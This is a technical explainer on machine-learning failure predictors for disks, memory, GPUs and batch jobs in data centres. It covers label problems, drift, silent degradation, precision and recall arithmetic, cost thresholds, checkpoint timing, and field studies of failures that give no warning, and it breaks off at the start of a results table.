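# Missed failures, data drift and silent degradation in machine-learning failure prediction for distributed systems

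## How a failure predictor works and how it can fail

A failure predictor is a model that uses recent monitoring data to estimate whether a computer component, a whole machine or a running job will fail within a set time. Companies that run clouds, storage fleets and clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) use these models because they have so much hardware that something breaks every day. Alibaba's cloud division logged about 31,000 disk trouble tickets in one year from a fleet of more than three million disks, or about 85 tickets a day (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *Robust Data Preprocessing for Machine-Learning-Based Disk Failure Prediction in Cloud Production Environments*). With a timely warning, staff can copy the data off a weak disk, or move customers' virtual machines (the software-defined computers that a cloud rents out) to another server before the fault interrupts them.

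The first failure predictors used fixed rules. Disk makers built SMART (Self-Monitoring, Analysis and Reporting Technology) into their drives to count errors and set a warning flag when a value crosses the maker's limit. Researchers soon tried to improve on the flag. *Significance of Disk Failure Prediction in Datacenters* (2017) mentions a Bayesian model that Hamerly and Elkan published in 2001, and a 2010 classifier by Featherstun and Fulp that used system log messages instead of SMART counters. Simple limits are still used alongside learned models, but they catch few failures by themselves. At Alibaba, 2.1% of the failures in the most common disk model were disks that an in-house rule on SMART values had reported as about to fail, and in the leading model of a second vendor, none were. Most recent predictors use ensembles of decision trees or neural networks to learn the warning signs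 from past failures.

### From telemetry to repair

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Falcon, a predictor that monitors GPU servers in a cluster at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Every minute, each server sends telemetry with 54 monitoring fields for each GPU, including temperature, power draw, clock speed, traffic over the links between chips, and memory errors.

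Raw readings are weak evidence of a fault, because a healthy GPU also runs hot under heavy load. Falcon therefore condenses a recent stretch of telemetry, the data window, into features: averages, slopes, counts of new errors, and the share of readings that went missing. It also compares each GPU with the up to seven others running the same task on the same server. If they are all hot, the cause is probably a heavy job, whereas if only one is hot, the cause is more likely to be that GPU itself.

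A model then converts the features into a score, which estimates the probability

*p*(*t*) = P(*t* < *T* ≤ *t* + *H* | *X*)

where *T* is the time of the next failure ticket, *X* is the telemetry in the data window that ends at time *t*, and *H* is the prediction horizon, the period ahead in which the failure must occur. Sun and colleagues set *H* at six hours.

Falcon raises an alert only if enough of the latest scores exceed a threshold, so that one odd reading does not trigger costly work. A cooldown then blocks repeat alerts about the same GPU. The production version scores new telemetry every 20 minutes and keeps only the first alert for each server within 48 hours.

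An alert is followed by mitigation, meaning any action that limits the harm of the expected failure. ByteDance moves the work to other servers and runs diagnostics and stress tests on the suspect one. Servers with confirmed faults go to repair or back to the manufacturer, and the others return to service or stay under observation. *Why does Prediction Accuracy Decrease over Time?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists gentler options at Microsoft's Azure cloud, such as rebooting the suspect server while preserving the state of its virtual machines, or making it less likely to receive new ones.

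Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures*, predict memory failures in Huawei's data centres. They make a prediction every five minutes, using five days of data. Each prediction covers a 30-day period that begins up to three hours later. The example dates below are invented, but they follow these time spans, with the full three hours before the period begins.

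| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March, 12:00 | The data window opens |
| 10 March, 12:00 | The data window closes, the model scores the memory module, and an alert goes out |
| 10 March, 15:00 | The prediction horizon opens |
| 18 March, 09:00 | The module fails |
| 9 April, 15:00 | The prediction horizon closes |

Lead time is the time between a correct warning and the failure, here 7 days and 21 hours. The three-hour gap is the minimum time the operator needs to empty the server. The alert would have come too late to count if the module had failed at 14:00 on 10 March, and it would have been a false alarm if the module had failed on 12 April.

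These settings differ enormously between systems. *Understanding Online Failure Prediction in Linux Through Complementary Multi-View Explainability* (Dória and Campos, 2026) predicts operating-system failures with a minimum lead time of five seconds and a period of five seconds after that. ByteDance uses two horizons. It trains its model to recognise the last six hours before a failure, but counts an alert as correct if the failure follows within 48 hours, because operators can still use a warning that early. Median lead times ran from 17 to 36 hours depending on the fault, so more than half of the successful alerts would have counted as false alarms if the limit had been six hours. Results from two papers are hard to compare unless both papers state what they counted as a correct prediction.

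### What operators predict, and from what

Disks have the longest public record. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026* (Amer and Long, 2026) analyses the daily files of Backblaze, a storage company that has published SMART readings for its whole fleet since 2013. The readings include hours of operation, temperature, and counts of damaged or suspect sectors, the small blocks in which a disk stores data. The files covered 40 SMART attributes in 2013 and 93 by the end of 2024, and each manufacturer reports its own selection in its own encoding. Backblaze judges drives by five error attributes. Drives with all five at zero failed at a rate of 0.40% a year, while drives with any of them above zero failed at 16.27%, about forty times the rate. Even so, most drives with a nonzero error attribute will still be running a year later. Some predictors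 also use performance data such as queue length and response time. *Towards Learned Predictability of Storage Systems* (2023) reviews one such study, which covered 380,000 drives.

Memory modules store extra bits that let the server detect and repair small errors. The server logs each repair as a correctable error. An error that the extra bits can't repair is called uncorrectable, and it can bring the system down. Memory predictors try to forecast uncorrectable errors from the log of correctable ones. According to *First CE Matters* (2022), these predictors usually look back only a week or two, partly because operators lack the infrastructure to store the full history.

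Predictors for whole machines have to cover software as well as hardware, since overheating, a memory leak or a wrong configuration can all bring down a server. The Azure model uses 23 measurements over 48 hours, from sources such as temperatures, input/output errors and Windows event messages. Dória and Campos use 371 measurements a second.

GPUs add their own error channel. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) defines an Xid error as a fault message that the NVIDIA driver writes to the operating system's log. The codes vary greatly in severity. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) classifies code 79 as a loss of contact between the server and the GPU, which requires a server reboot, and code 94 as a contained memory error, which requires only an application restart.

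Batch jobs are programs that run to completion without a user present, and a failure predictor for them predicts the outcome of the job. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, predict job failures in a 2011 record of 670,000 jobs from a Google cluster. Their inputs are the processor time, memory and disk space that the user requested, plus actual use in the job's first five minutes, so they had to drop every job that ended sooner.

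### Four outcomes, two measures

Whatever the target, an alert policy that answers yes or no can turn out in four ways. Salfner (2010), in *Proactive Fault Management*, a lecture on the subject, sets them out as a correct alarm (true positive, TP), a false alarm (false positive, FP), a missing alarm (false negative, FN) and a correct silence (true negative, TN). Two ratios describe the errors:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of warnings that a real fault bears out.
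- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of actual failures that the predictor caught.

Many papers combine them into a single figure, F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

In Sun and colleagues' test on one GPU memory fault, Falcon reached a precision of 0.611 and a recall of 0.423, which is consistent with catching 11 of 26 failures, missing 15 and raising seven false alarms. When the researchers removed the rule that several scores must exceed the threshold, recall rose to 0.692 and precision fell to 0.290. Every predictor faces this trade-off between precision and recall. A predictor whose threshold is above every possible score raises no alarms and misses every failure, while one whose threshold every score passes has perfect recall, but its precision falls to the share of components that fail, which is very small in most fleets.

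### Where labels come from

Both ratios and the training depend on labels, which are records of whether each component failed or stayed healthy. Operators take them from repair records. Backblaze counts a drive as failed when staff replace it because it has stopped working or looks likely to do so soon, and it checks the repair ticket when a drive disappears from the daily files. Alibaba's tickets come from automatic checks on logs and SMART values, while ByteDance's confirmed alerts come from engineers' diagnostics. There is no common definition of a disk failure, so a label partly reflects the practices of the company that assigned it.

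The records also don't always make clear whether a drive failed. Of the 504,656 large drives in the Backblaze files, 31,899 have a failure flag, while 120,377 had left service by mid-2026 without one. Most of the drives that left without a flag went in bulk retirements. Drives with a SMART warning left singly or in small groups at nearly six times the rate of drives without one, and Amer and Long suggest that staff may have removed some because of the warning. A further 1,026 drives reappear in the files after their failure flag.

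Even with better record-keeping, labels arrive late, because a "healthy" prediction with a 30-day horizon cannot be confirmed until the 30 days have passed. Han and colleagues point out that this delay affects training. If a disk fails just after the training data end, its last days stay in the training set labeled as healthy, although the disk was already in decline.

Failures are also rare. Ten of the 15 disk models that Han and colleagues examined had annual failure rates below 1%, and Lyu and colleagues cite job-failure rates below one in a thousand. Li and colleagues wanted enough failures in each batch of new data, so they updated their prediction models weekly for Azure data, monthly for Backblaze data and every two months for Alibaba data. Once operators move all work off a suspect server, they may never learn whether it would have failed.

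### Three ways the world can move

Labels describe the past, and operators keep changing their hardware, software and workloads, so the training data may no longer match the current system. This mismatch is generally called drift, but Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) found in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that researchers use one term for different changes and several terms for the same change. Let *X* be the telemetry in the data window and *Y* be whether a failure follows within the horizon. Their joint distribution is P(*X*, *Y*) = P(*X*) × P(*Y* | *X*), and either factor can change.

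Data drift is a change in P(*X*), the distribution of the inputs. Dória and Campos note that a Linux server's telemetry can shift fundamentally when the server switches from processor-heavy work to work that mostly reads and writes to disk. The server may be no closer to failure than before.

Concept drift is a change in P(*Y* | *X*), so that the same readings now imply a different risk. Yu and colleagues found such a difference between two Intel server platforms. Uncorrectable errors came mainly from faults within a single memory chip on Purley, but mainly from faults across several chips on its more advanced successor, Whitley, possibly because the error-correcting codes differ. If an operator trained a model on Purley servers and then gradually replaced them with Whitley ones, the model would be using the wrong pattern to predict errors. Many papers, including Lyu and colleagues', use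 "concept drift" for a change in either P(*X*) or P(*Y* | *X*).

The failure rate P(*Y*) can also change. Amer and Long found that individual drive models at Backblaze fail more often in some years than in others. When their forecasts ignored this variation, ranges meant to contain 95% of the annual failure counts contained only 44%. When the forecasts allowed for it, the ranges contained 92%. If failing drives show the same signs every year, recall stays the same, but precision drops in years with fewer failures because a smaller share of the drives with those signs are about to fail. An operator could mistake that drop for a fault in the predictor.

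### Why nobody may notice

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) explains that a machine-learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. This loss of predictive performance is called silent degradation when no alarm or routine report reveals it. Ordinary software faults, by contrast, tend to produce an error message or an outage.

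Failure predictors are especially prone to silent degradation because their normal output is the absence of a warning. If a firmware update renames an error counter and the model receives zeros in its place from then on, the scores fall and the alerts stop. To an operator, the alert screen then looks the same as it would for a healthy fleet.

High precision does not show that a predictor catches most failures, because precision does not count the failures it misses. In one month on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs, the ByteDance system raised 50 alerts and engineers confirmed 40 of them, a precision of 0.8. Sun and colleagues give no recall for the deployment because the total number of failures is confidential. A company may know its own total, but someone still has to match every failure ticket against the earlier alerts after the prediction horizon has passed.

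Automatic checks help only partly. A test on the inputs needs no labels, but it can raise false alarms because a change in the data does not always hurt the predictions. A test on the model's errors avoids this problem, but Bayram and colleagues caution that it requires quick feedback, which failure labels seldom provide. There is also little evidence that monitoring works in practice. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluate it in live production.

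The alert log cannot show how many failures a predictor misses, so researchers use other methods. Some use probability theory to work out the limits of any predictor when failures are rare. Others study hardware and monitoring systems in the field, looking for failures that left no usable trace in the telemetry. Researchers also replay historical records in time order to see how a model's performance changes, or run controlled experiments, in some of which they inject faults to obtain the labels that real fleets lack. Fewer reports come from operators who use predictors daily.

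## The arithmetic of rare and missed failures

The rarity of failures limits any predictor, even one with clean telemetry and no drift. In a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 machines, 100 fail each week, a weekly base rate of 0.1%. A predictor scores every machine once a week, with a recall of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it flags one in a thousand of the machines that stay healthy.

| | Fails this week | Stays healthy | Total |
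|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| No alarm | 50 | 99,800 | 99,850 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 50/150, or 33%. Two alarms in three are false, even though the model is right about 99.9% of the healthy machines. In general,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *r* is recall, *b* the base rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, precision depends mostly on how *f* compares with *b*. To reach a precision of 90% at the same recall, this predictor could raise fewer than six false alarms a week among 99,900 healthy machines. On a test set with equal numbers of failed and healthy machines, the same predictor would show a precision of 99.8%. Overall accuracy is no better a guide: the predictor is right about 99.85% of all machines, and a predictor that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.9%.

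A false-alarm rate also needs a unit of time. Huawei's memory predictor runs every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. If each prediction had an independent 0.1% chance of being a false alarm, every healthy machine would average two false alarms a week, or about 200,000 across the fleet. The real number would be much lower, because successive scores for one machine are usually similar and cooldown rules suppress repeats. Even so, a rate per prediction and a rate per machine-week can differ by a factor of a thousand.

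### Choosing the threshold

*Significance of Disk Failure Prediction in Datacenters* approximates the trade-off between misses and false alarms with the curve *r*^*k* + (1 − *f*)^*k* = 1, where a larger *k* means a better predictor. The hypothetical predictor lies on the curve with *k* ≈ 7.1. The table below uses that curve to estimate its performance at other thresholds. Mitigation costs one unit per alarm, and the last three columns give the total weekly cost if a missed failure costs 5, 20 or 100 units.

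| False-alarm rate | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Cost, miss = 5 | Cost, miss = 20 | Cost, miss = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 0 | 100 | 0 | – | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 36 | 64 | 10 | 78% | **366** | 1,326 | 6,446 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 50 | 100 | 33% | 400 | **1,150** | 5,150 |
| 1% | 69 | 31 | 999 | 6% | 1,223 | 1,688 | **4,168** |
| 5% | 85 | 15 | 4,995 | 2% | 5,155 | 5,380 | 6,580 |

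The best threshold depends on the cost of a miss, and when misses are expensive, the lowest-cost policy has a precision of only 6%. The general rule, given in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), is to take the action with the lower expected cost. Suppose an unmitigated failure costs *L*, and mitigation prevents the whole loss but costs *m* whether or not the machine was about to fail. Mitigation then has the lower expected cost when the machine's failure probability exceeds *m*/*L*.

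*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as *C*FP / (*C*FP + *C*FN), where *C*FP and *C*FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. The two forms agree if *C*FN is *L* − *m*, the extra cost of a miss over a hit. Elkan warns that people often mistakenly measure different costs from different baselines. His example is a widely used credit dataset in which refusing a bad customer costs 0 and refusing a good one costs 1, although the bank's cash is the same in both cases.

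The rule compares *m*/*L* with the individual machine's probability of failure, so average precision is the wrong number to use. In the table, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% adds 19 hits and 899 false alarms, so about 2% of the extra alarms are genuine. These alarms are worth acting on if a miss costs 100 units, which sets the threshold at 1%, but not if a miss costs 20, which sets it at 5%.

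Yu and colleagues use a similar calculation for Huawei's cloud. Most virtual machines keep running while they move to another server, but the researchers assume that 10% have to stop. The share of interruptions that a predictor prevents is then (1 − 0.1/precision) × recall. In the hypothetical fleet, this share is 35% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, precision is below 0.1, and there are 38% more interruptions than there would be without the predictor. On Intel's Purley servers, a model with 0.54 precision and 0.80 recall prevented 65% of interruptions, while one with 0.61 precision and 0.62 recall prevented 52%.

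A predictor with very low precision can still be useful if mitigation takes very little computing time. Boixaderas, Vicente and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Mitigation of Uncorrected DRAM Errors in the Field*, replayed two years of memory-error logs from the MareNostrum 3 supercomputer in Barcelona. The logs held 259,270 events and only 67 failures that would have ended a running job. With its best threshold, a random-forest predictor (an ensemble of decision trees) caught 40 of the 67 at a precision of 0.04%, partly because the researchers counted repeated mitigations before one failure as false positives. It still cut the loss of computing time by 52%. A mitigation took two node-minutes (two minutes of one machine's time), while the average failure lost about 1,100 node-hours, based on the paper's totals, so *m*/*L* was about 0.003%.

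Even acting on every logged event cut the loss by 46%, although it caught only 42 failures because the other 25 had no logged event in the preceding day. When the researchers increased the compute time lost to each mitigation to ten node-minutes, acting on every event became slightly worse than doing nothing. This is expected under the rule, because *m*/*L* rises to 0.015%, close to the 0.016% of events after which mitigation could catch a failure.

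The policy that saved the most, 54%, had a recall of only 39%. It acted more readily when the running job had a lot of work to lose, so it missed more failures, but the ones it missed destroyed less work. Recall counts every miss equally, so it is a poor way to rank predictors when failures differ this much in the work they destroy.

Moving the random forest's threshold 5% away from its best value raised the total loss from 35,543 to 40,740 node-hours, slightly more than the loss from acting on every event.

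### Scores that are not probabilities

The cost rule works only if the model's scores are calibrated probabilities, so that about 20% of the cases scored 0.2, for example, turn out positive. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that an operator can then recompute the threshold whenever costs or base rates change. Boixaderas and colleagues tried the rule with uncalibrated scores from the random forest, multiplying each score by the amount of work at risk. This did worse than a single tuned threshold at every mitigation cost they tested.

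One common cause of inflated scores is the way engineers deal with rarity. They often discard most of the healthy examples so that the model sees failures more often in training, and the model then learns the wrong base rate. Elkan derives the correction, which is simplest in odds, the probability of failure divided by the probability of no failure:

new odds = old odds × [*b*′/(1 − *b*′)] / [*b*/(1 − *b*)]

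Here *b* is the base rate in training and *b*′ is the base rate in the fleet. If half the training examples were failures, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.9% in a fleet with a base rate of 0.1%. If weekly failures in that fleet then drop from 100 to 50, the same score corresponds to about 0.45%, and an alarm at that score may no longer be worth acting on.

Elkan's correction assumes that failing and healthy machines each still look as they did in the training data. It therefore handles a change in the failure rate, but it can't repair a model when the warning signs of failure have changed. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) adds that a model may be calibrated only around its current threshold and very unreliable elsewhere, which matters when an operator moves the threshold.

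### Why a fall in recall is hard to see

If the predictor's true recall in the hypothetical fleet drops from 0.5 to 0.4, hits fall from 50 a week to 40. The operator then receives 140 alarms a week instead of 150, and precision falls from 33% to 29%. The weekly number of alarms would vary by about 12 through chance alone, so a drop of 10 doesn't look unusual in the alarm log.

Matching failures against alarms gives a direct estimate of recall, but that estimate is noisy as well. With *n* independent failures, the 95% interval is roughly

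*r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*)

With 100 failures and a recall of 0.5, this is plus or minus 10 percentage points. One week at 0.42 is therefore weak evidence of a decline. To compare two periods, the operator needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

failures in each, where 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false conclusion when nothing has changed and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The results for a starting recall of 0.5 are:

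| Recall falls to | Failures needed in each period | At 100 failures a week | At 10 failures a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36 | under 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 0.4 | 385 | 4 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 0.45 | 1,560 | 16 weeks | 3 years |

Operators of a large fleet can detect a collapse in recall quickly if they check for it, but a moderate decline can go undetected for months. In a fleet of 10,000 machines with the same base rate, the hardware may well change before the operator has seen enough failures to detect a ten-point fall in recall.

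Real samples are often smaller than these. On MareNostrum 3, the random forest predicted 40 of 67 failures in two years of data from about 3,000 machines, which gives an interval for recall of about 48% to 71%. In the ByteDance test on one type of GPU memory fault, it was 11 of 26, which gives an interval of about 26% to 61%.

Failures also come in clusters, which makes the formula too optimistic. The MareNostrum logs originally contained 333 uncorrected errors. Boixaderas and colleagues kept only the first error on a machine within a week, because staff took the machine out of service after that error. This left the 67. The later errors in a burst were much easier to predict. Counting all 333 would have raised the measured recall and narrowed its interval.

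The label delay, which is 30 days with a prediction horizon like Huawei's, slows detection further. Grouping failures by the date they happened avoids the wait, but some of those failures will have valid alarms from before the decline, so the measured recall falls only gradually. In the hypothetical fleet, detecting a drop from 0.5 to 0.4 takes about eight weeks: nearly four weeks to collect enough failures, plus 30 days for the last prediction horizons to end. The model misses about 80 extra failures in that time, and the test still has a one-in-five chance of not detecting the drop.

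### What misses cost in a disk farm

The harm from those extra misses depends on the system the predictor monitors. *Significance of Disk Failure Prediction in Datacenters* models a farm of 100,000 disks in groups of ten. Each group uses RAID 6, which can rebuild the data after any two disks fail, so a group loses data only if a third disk fails before the rebuild finishes. The model assumes that staff replace every correctly flagged disk before it fails, which reduces the effective failure rate from λ to λ(1 − *r*).

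In the paper's results, the expected time to data loss barely rises as recall improves from zero, then climbs steeply at high recall. This is largely because data is lost only when three failures overlap. When rebuilding is quick compared with the time between failures, the rate of data loss in a group varies roughly with the cube of the failure rate, so prediction with recall *r* multiplies the expected time to data loss by about 1/(1 − *r*)³. This factor is 8 at a recall of 0.5, 125 at 0.8 and 1,000 at 0.9. A ten-point fall in recall therefore removes more protection when the predictor was better to begin with. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 makes data loss eight times as frequent, compared with 1.7 times for a fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

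The paper's absolute times are not reliable. Its text puts the expected time to data loss with a ten-hour rebuild above five years once recall exceeds 0.88, but its table gives 385 days at a recall of 0.90. The paper also assumes that a disk lasts five years on average, so about 18% fail each year, whereas most disk models in Alibaba's fleet had annual failure rates below 1%. It compares its formula with a more realistic simulation only for single groups. The formula's time to data loss was about 20% too long for a group that survives two failures, and 3.5 times too long for one that survives three.

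The model also assumes that misses are spread evenly over the farm, but silent degradation may concentrate them. Suppose that a firmware update makes the predictor miss every failure of one disk model, and that those disks fill 20% of the groups. If the predictor catches every failure in the other groups, average recall is 0.8. By the cube rule, this farm would lose data 25 times as often as one with a recall of 0.8 in every group. An operator who tracks only the fleet-wide average would see no difference between the two.

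Replacing healthy disks also costs money, $375 per disk according to the paper. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, these replacements cost about $37,500 each time the predictor scores all the disks in the farm.

### Checkpoints timed for a predictor

A large training job can lose work from a single failure, because the GPUs run in step and all of them have to stop. The job therefore saves its state at regular intervals, and after a failure it restarts from the latest of these checkpoints. Let *C* be the time to save a checkpoint, *T* the interval between checkpoints and *M* the mean time between failures of the whole system. A failure strikes halfway through an interval on average, so the share of time wasted, leaving out the restart itself, is

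waste = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

This is smallest at *T* = √(2*MC*), a formula that Young published in 1974.

Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of fault prediction on checkpointing strategies*, add a predictor to the calculation. When it gives a warning, the job saves an extra checkpoint just before the expected failure. Only unpredicted failures, a share 1 − *r*, then destroy half an interval of work. The waste becomes

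waste = *C*/*T* + (1/*M*) × [(1 − *r*)*T*/2 + *D* + *R* + *aC*]

where *D* is the downtime, *R* the time to reload the checkpoint, and *a* the number of alarms per actual failure, which equals recall divided by precision. The terms *D*, *R* and *aC* do not depend on *T*. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives −*C*/*T*² + (1 − *r*)/(2*M*) = 0, and so the best interval is

*T* = √(2*MC*/(1 − *r*))

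A good predictor therefore lets the operator save checkpoints less often, which makes the job more vulnerable if recall later drops. The table below uses *M* = 240 minutes and *C* = 5 minutes and leaves out *D*, *R* and *aC*.

| Situation | Interval | Time spent saving | Work lost to failures | Total waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 49 min | 10.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |
| Recall 0.75, interval tuned for it | 98 min | 5.1% | 5.1% | 10.2% |
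| Recall falls to 0.25 unnoticed | 98 min | 5.1% | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| Recall falls to 0.25, operator retunes | 57 min | 8.8% | 8.8% | 17.7% |
| Recall falls to 0 unnoticed | 98 min | 5.1% | 20.4% | 25.5% |

With a recall of 0.25 and the old interval, the job wastes as much time as it would with no predictor. Retuning the interval recovers only 2.7 of the 10.2 points lost, so most of the loss comes from the missed failures themselves. If the operator had tuned the interval for a recall of 0.9, the benefit would disappear once recall fell to about 0.47.

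Extra checkpoints make the comparison slightly worse for the degraded predictor. Suppose precision was 0.5 when recall was 0.75, and the number of false alarms stays the same as recall falls. The term *aC*/*M* adds 3.1 points of waste before the fall and 2.1 points after it. Waste is then 22.5% with the degraded predictor, compared with 20.4% with no predictor.

The formula rests on several simplifications:

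- The predictor gives the exact time of each failure, early enough to save a checkpoint. Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2013), in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction*, count any later warning as a miss. They list one published predictor whose recall is 40% with ten seconds' warning, 20% with a minute's and 3% with ten minutes', so very little of it would be left for a job that needs five minutes to save.
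- Two events, whether failures or alarms, rarely fall within one interval. To ensure this, the 2012 paper limits *T* to 0.27 of the mean time between events, which is at most 65 minutes in this example. The 98-minute interval is well outside that limit, though the researchers' simulations agreed closely with the formula even when they ignored the limit.
- The job reacts to every alarm. The 2013 paper proves that it is better to ignore an alarm when the time since the last checkpoint is shorter than the cost of the extra checkpoint divided by precision. This is the *m*/*L* rule again, with the unsaved work as the loss.
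- Restarting takes the same time whatever the interval. *SPARe* (2026) notes that when restarts account for most of the lost time, maximising the system's availability leads to a different formula for the interval.

Aupy and colleagues found that higher recall reduced waste considerably in most of their simulations, while higher precision made little difference, because an unnecessary checkpoint usually wastes much less time than a missed failure. The exception was a system with very frequent failures and low precision, where false alarms took up so much time that better recall hardly helped.

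The numbers in the example are severe but plausible. *From Detection to Recovery* cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 186 minutes, when Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 GPUs. The example's five-minute checkpoint save is long, however. On the 504-GPU cluster in the same report, a save took between 18 and 32 seconds. With Meta's failure rate and a 30-second save, waste would be 7.3% without a predictor, 3.7% with a recall of 0.75, and 7.3% again if recall fell unnoticed to 0.25. The smaller cluster had a failure only every 56 hours, so the same fall would waste about 0.7% of computing time there. Reloading a checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average, a delay that a predictor avoids only if the operator can move the work before the failure.

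All of these calculations take recall as an input. In their simulations, Aupy and colleagues marked each failure as predicted with a fixed probability *r*, so recall could not decline unless they lowered it. The published predictors they list have recalls from 3% to 90%. The recall of a particular fleet's predictor and the rate at which it will decline have to come from records of real failures, because no formula can give either.

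## Field studies of failures that give little or no warning

A model can predict a failure only if the failing component's telemetry differs from that of healthy components. Failures without such a difference limit the recall that any model can reach with the available telemetry while keeping its alarms precise enough to act on. Researchers estimate this limit by checking whether the telemetry changed before each recorded failure in a large fleet.

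### Disks with clean SMART counters

Pinheiro, Weber and Barroso (2007), in *Failure Trends in a Large Disk Drive Population*, followed more than 100,000 drives at Google for nine months. Four SMART counters were strongly linked to failure. One counts scan errors, which are faults a drive finds while checking its own surface. In the 60 days after its first scan error, a drive was 39 times as likely to fail as a drive without one. The other three counters track damaged or suspect sectors, and after the first count on any of them, a drive was 14 to 21 times as likely to fail.

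Even so, more than 56% of the drives that failed had a zero on all four counters. When the researchers added every other SMART attribute except temperature, more than 36% of the failed drives still showed no warning sign. The second figure makes prediction look easier than it is, because it counts seek errors as a warning sign although over 72% of all the drives had them. Pinheiro and his co-authors concluded that SMART data alone were unlikely to support accurate predictions for individual drives. They expected practical models to catch far fewer failures than these figures allow, because such models must also keep false alarms low.

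The share of failures without warning was lower among Backblaze's drives. Amer and Long count a drive as having given warning from the first day that any of the company's five error attributes is above zero. By this measure, 23.8% of the 31,899 failures between 2013 and mid-2026 came without warning.

| Notice given by the first warning | Share of failures | Number of drives |
|---|---|---|
| No notice at all | 23.8% | 7,589 |
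| Under a day | 2.7% | 850 |
| Two days to a week | 6.1% | 1,938 |
| Over a week, up to 30 days | 9.3% | 2,971 |
| Longer still | 58.2% | 18,551 |

Backblaze's *What SMART Stats Tell Us About Hard Drives* reported in 2016, when the company had 67,814 drives, that almost the same share of failures, 23.3%, came without a warning. But the share with a warning has varied considerably from year to year. It was 88% in 2014, 59% in 2017 and 79% in 2025.

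The ceiling also depends on how much notice the operator needs. An operator who needs more than a week's notice misses the failures in the first three rows of the table, about a third of the total. Only 39% of the failures from 2014 to 2026 were on drives that already had a warning on 1 January of the year they failed, when a forecast for the whole year would be made.

Many of the older warnings are of limited use because they do not show when the drive will fail. Warned drives fail at 16.3% a year, or about 1.3% in 30 days, so a predictor with a 30-day horizon that flagged every warned drive would catch roughly three quarters of failures at a precision of about 1.3%. The remaining failures are among the drives without a warning, of which about one in 3,000 fails in 30 days. A predictor can do better than this by using the size and growth rate of the counts and the drive's age and model,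 but it has very little information when every counter is at zero.

Part of the difference between the two companies comes from how they define failure. Backblaze removes some drives because of these same five attributes and counts them as failures. This raises the share of failures that appear to have had a warning, since some of those drives might have run for years. Google did not use SMART values in its repair diagnostics when it collected its data, so this does not affect its figures. Google's figures may instead understate that share, because it counted any drive that staff replaced during a repair. Pinheiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which manufacturers found no defect in 15% to 60% of the drives that customers returned as failed. If the fault was in a cable or a controller, the drive's own counters would have shown no warning.

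Manufacturers also differ in what they report. At Backblaze, 80% of failed Seagate drives had a warning, compared with 64% of failed Toshiba drives. But Seagates made up 99% of the drives that ever had a count on two of the five attributes, reported uncorrectable errors and command timeouts. Using only the three attributes that all manufacturers report lowers the share of failures with a warning across the fleet from 76% to 72%. A company that changes suppliers could therefore reduce the highest recall its predictor can reach, even if the new drives are just as reliable.

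### Sudden memory errors

Memory predictors depend almost entirely on the log of correctable errors, so they miss modules that fail without logging one first. Whether errors can be corrected depends on the server's error-correcting code. A server reads memory in bursts of eight transfers, each with 64 data bits and eight check bits. A strong code such as Chipkill can correct any errors from a single memory chip but may fail when errors spread over two or more chips. Current Intel platforms have a weaker code, partly because Intel uses some of the check bits for other purposes, and this code can also fail on certain error patterns within one chip.

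Researchers divide uncorrectable errors into two kinds. A predictable error begins as correctable errors and gets worse over time. A sudden error occurs when a component breaks and immediately corrupts data, with no correctable errors beforehand. "Predictable" means only that the log contains earlier errors a model can use, so a model may still fail to predict the uncorrectable error.

*Exploring Error Bits for Memory Failure Prediction* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined logs from about 200,000 Intel servers. Of the modules with uncorrectable errors, 29% had failed suddenly in the nine months of training data and 33% in the three months of test data. The 2024 study by Yu and colleagues covered about 250,000 servers at Huawei and compared Intel's Purley and Whitley platforms and Huawei's ARM-based K920. The share that failed suddenly was 27% on Purley, 58% on Whitley and 18% on K920.

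The Whitley figure comes from just over 400 failed modules. With that many, chance would move it by only about five percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between the platforms. Yu and colleagues suspect that the different error-correcting codes caused the gap, but they add that workload, server age and other protective features could have contributed.

Both studies removed the modules with sudden errors before training and testing, because those modules had no data to predict from. That is a reasonable way to compare models, but it means that the published recall covers only the predictable failures. An operator wants the share of all failures that the predictor catches, which is

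recall on all failures = reported recall × (1 − sudden share)

The next table applies this to the 2024 results for LightGBM, an ensemble of decision trees. The last column assumes that sudden failures made up the same share of the test data as of the whole data set.

| Platform | Sudden share | Precision | Reported recall | Recall on all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
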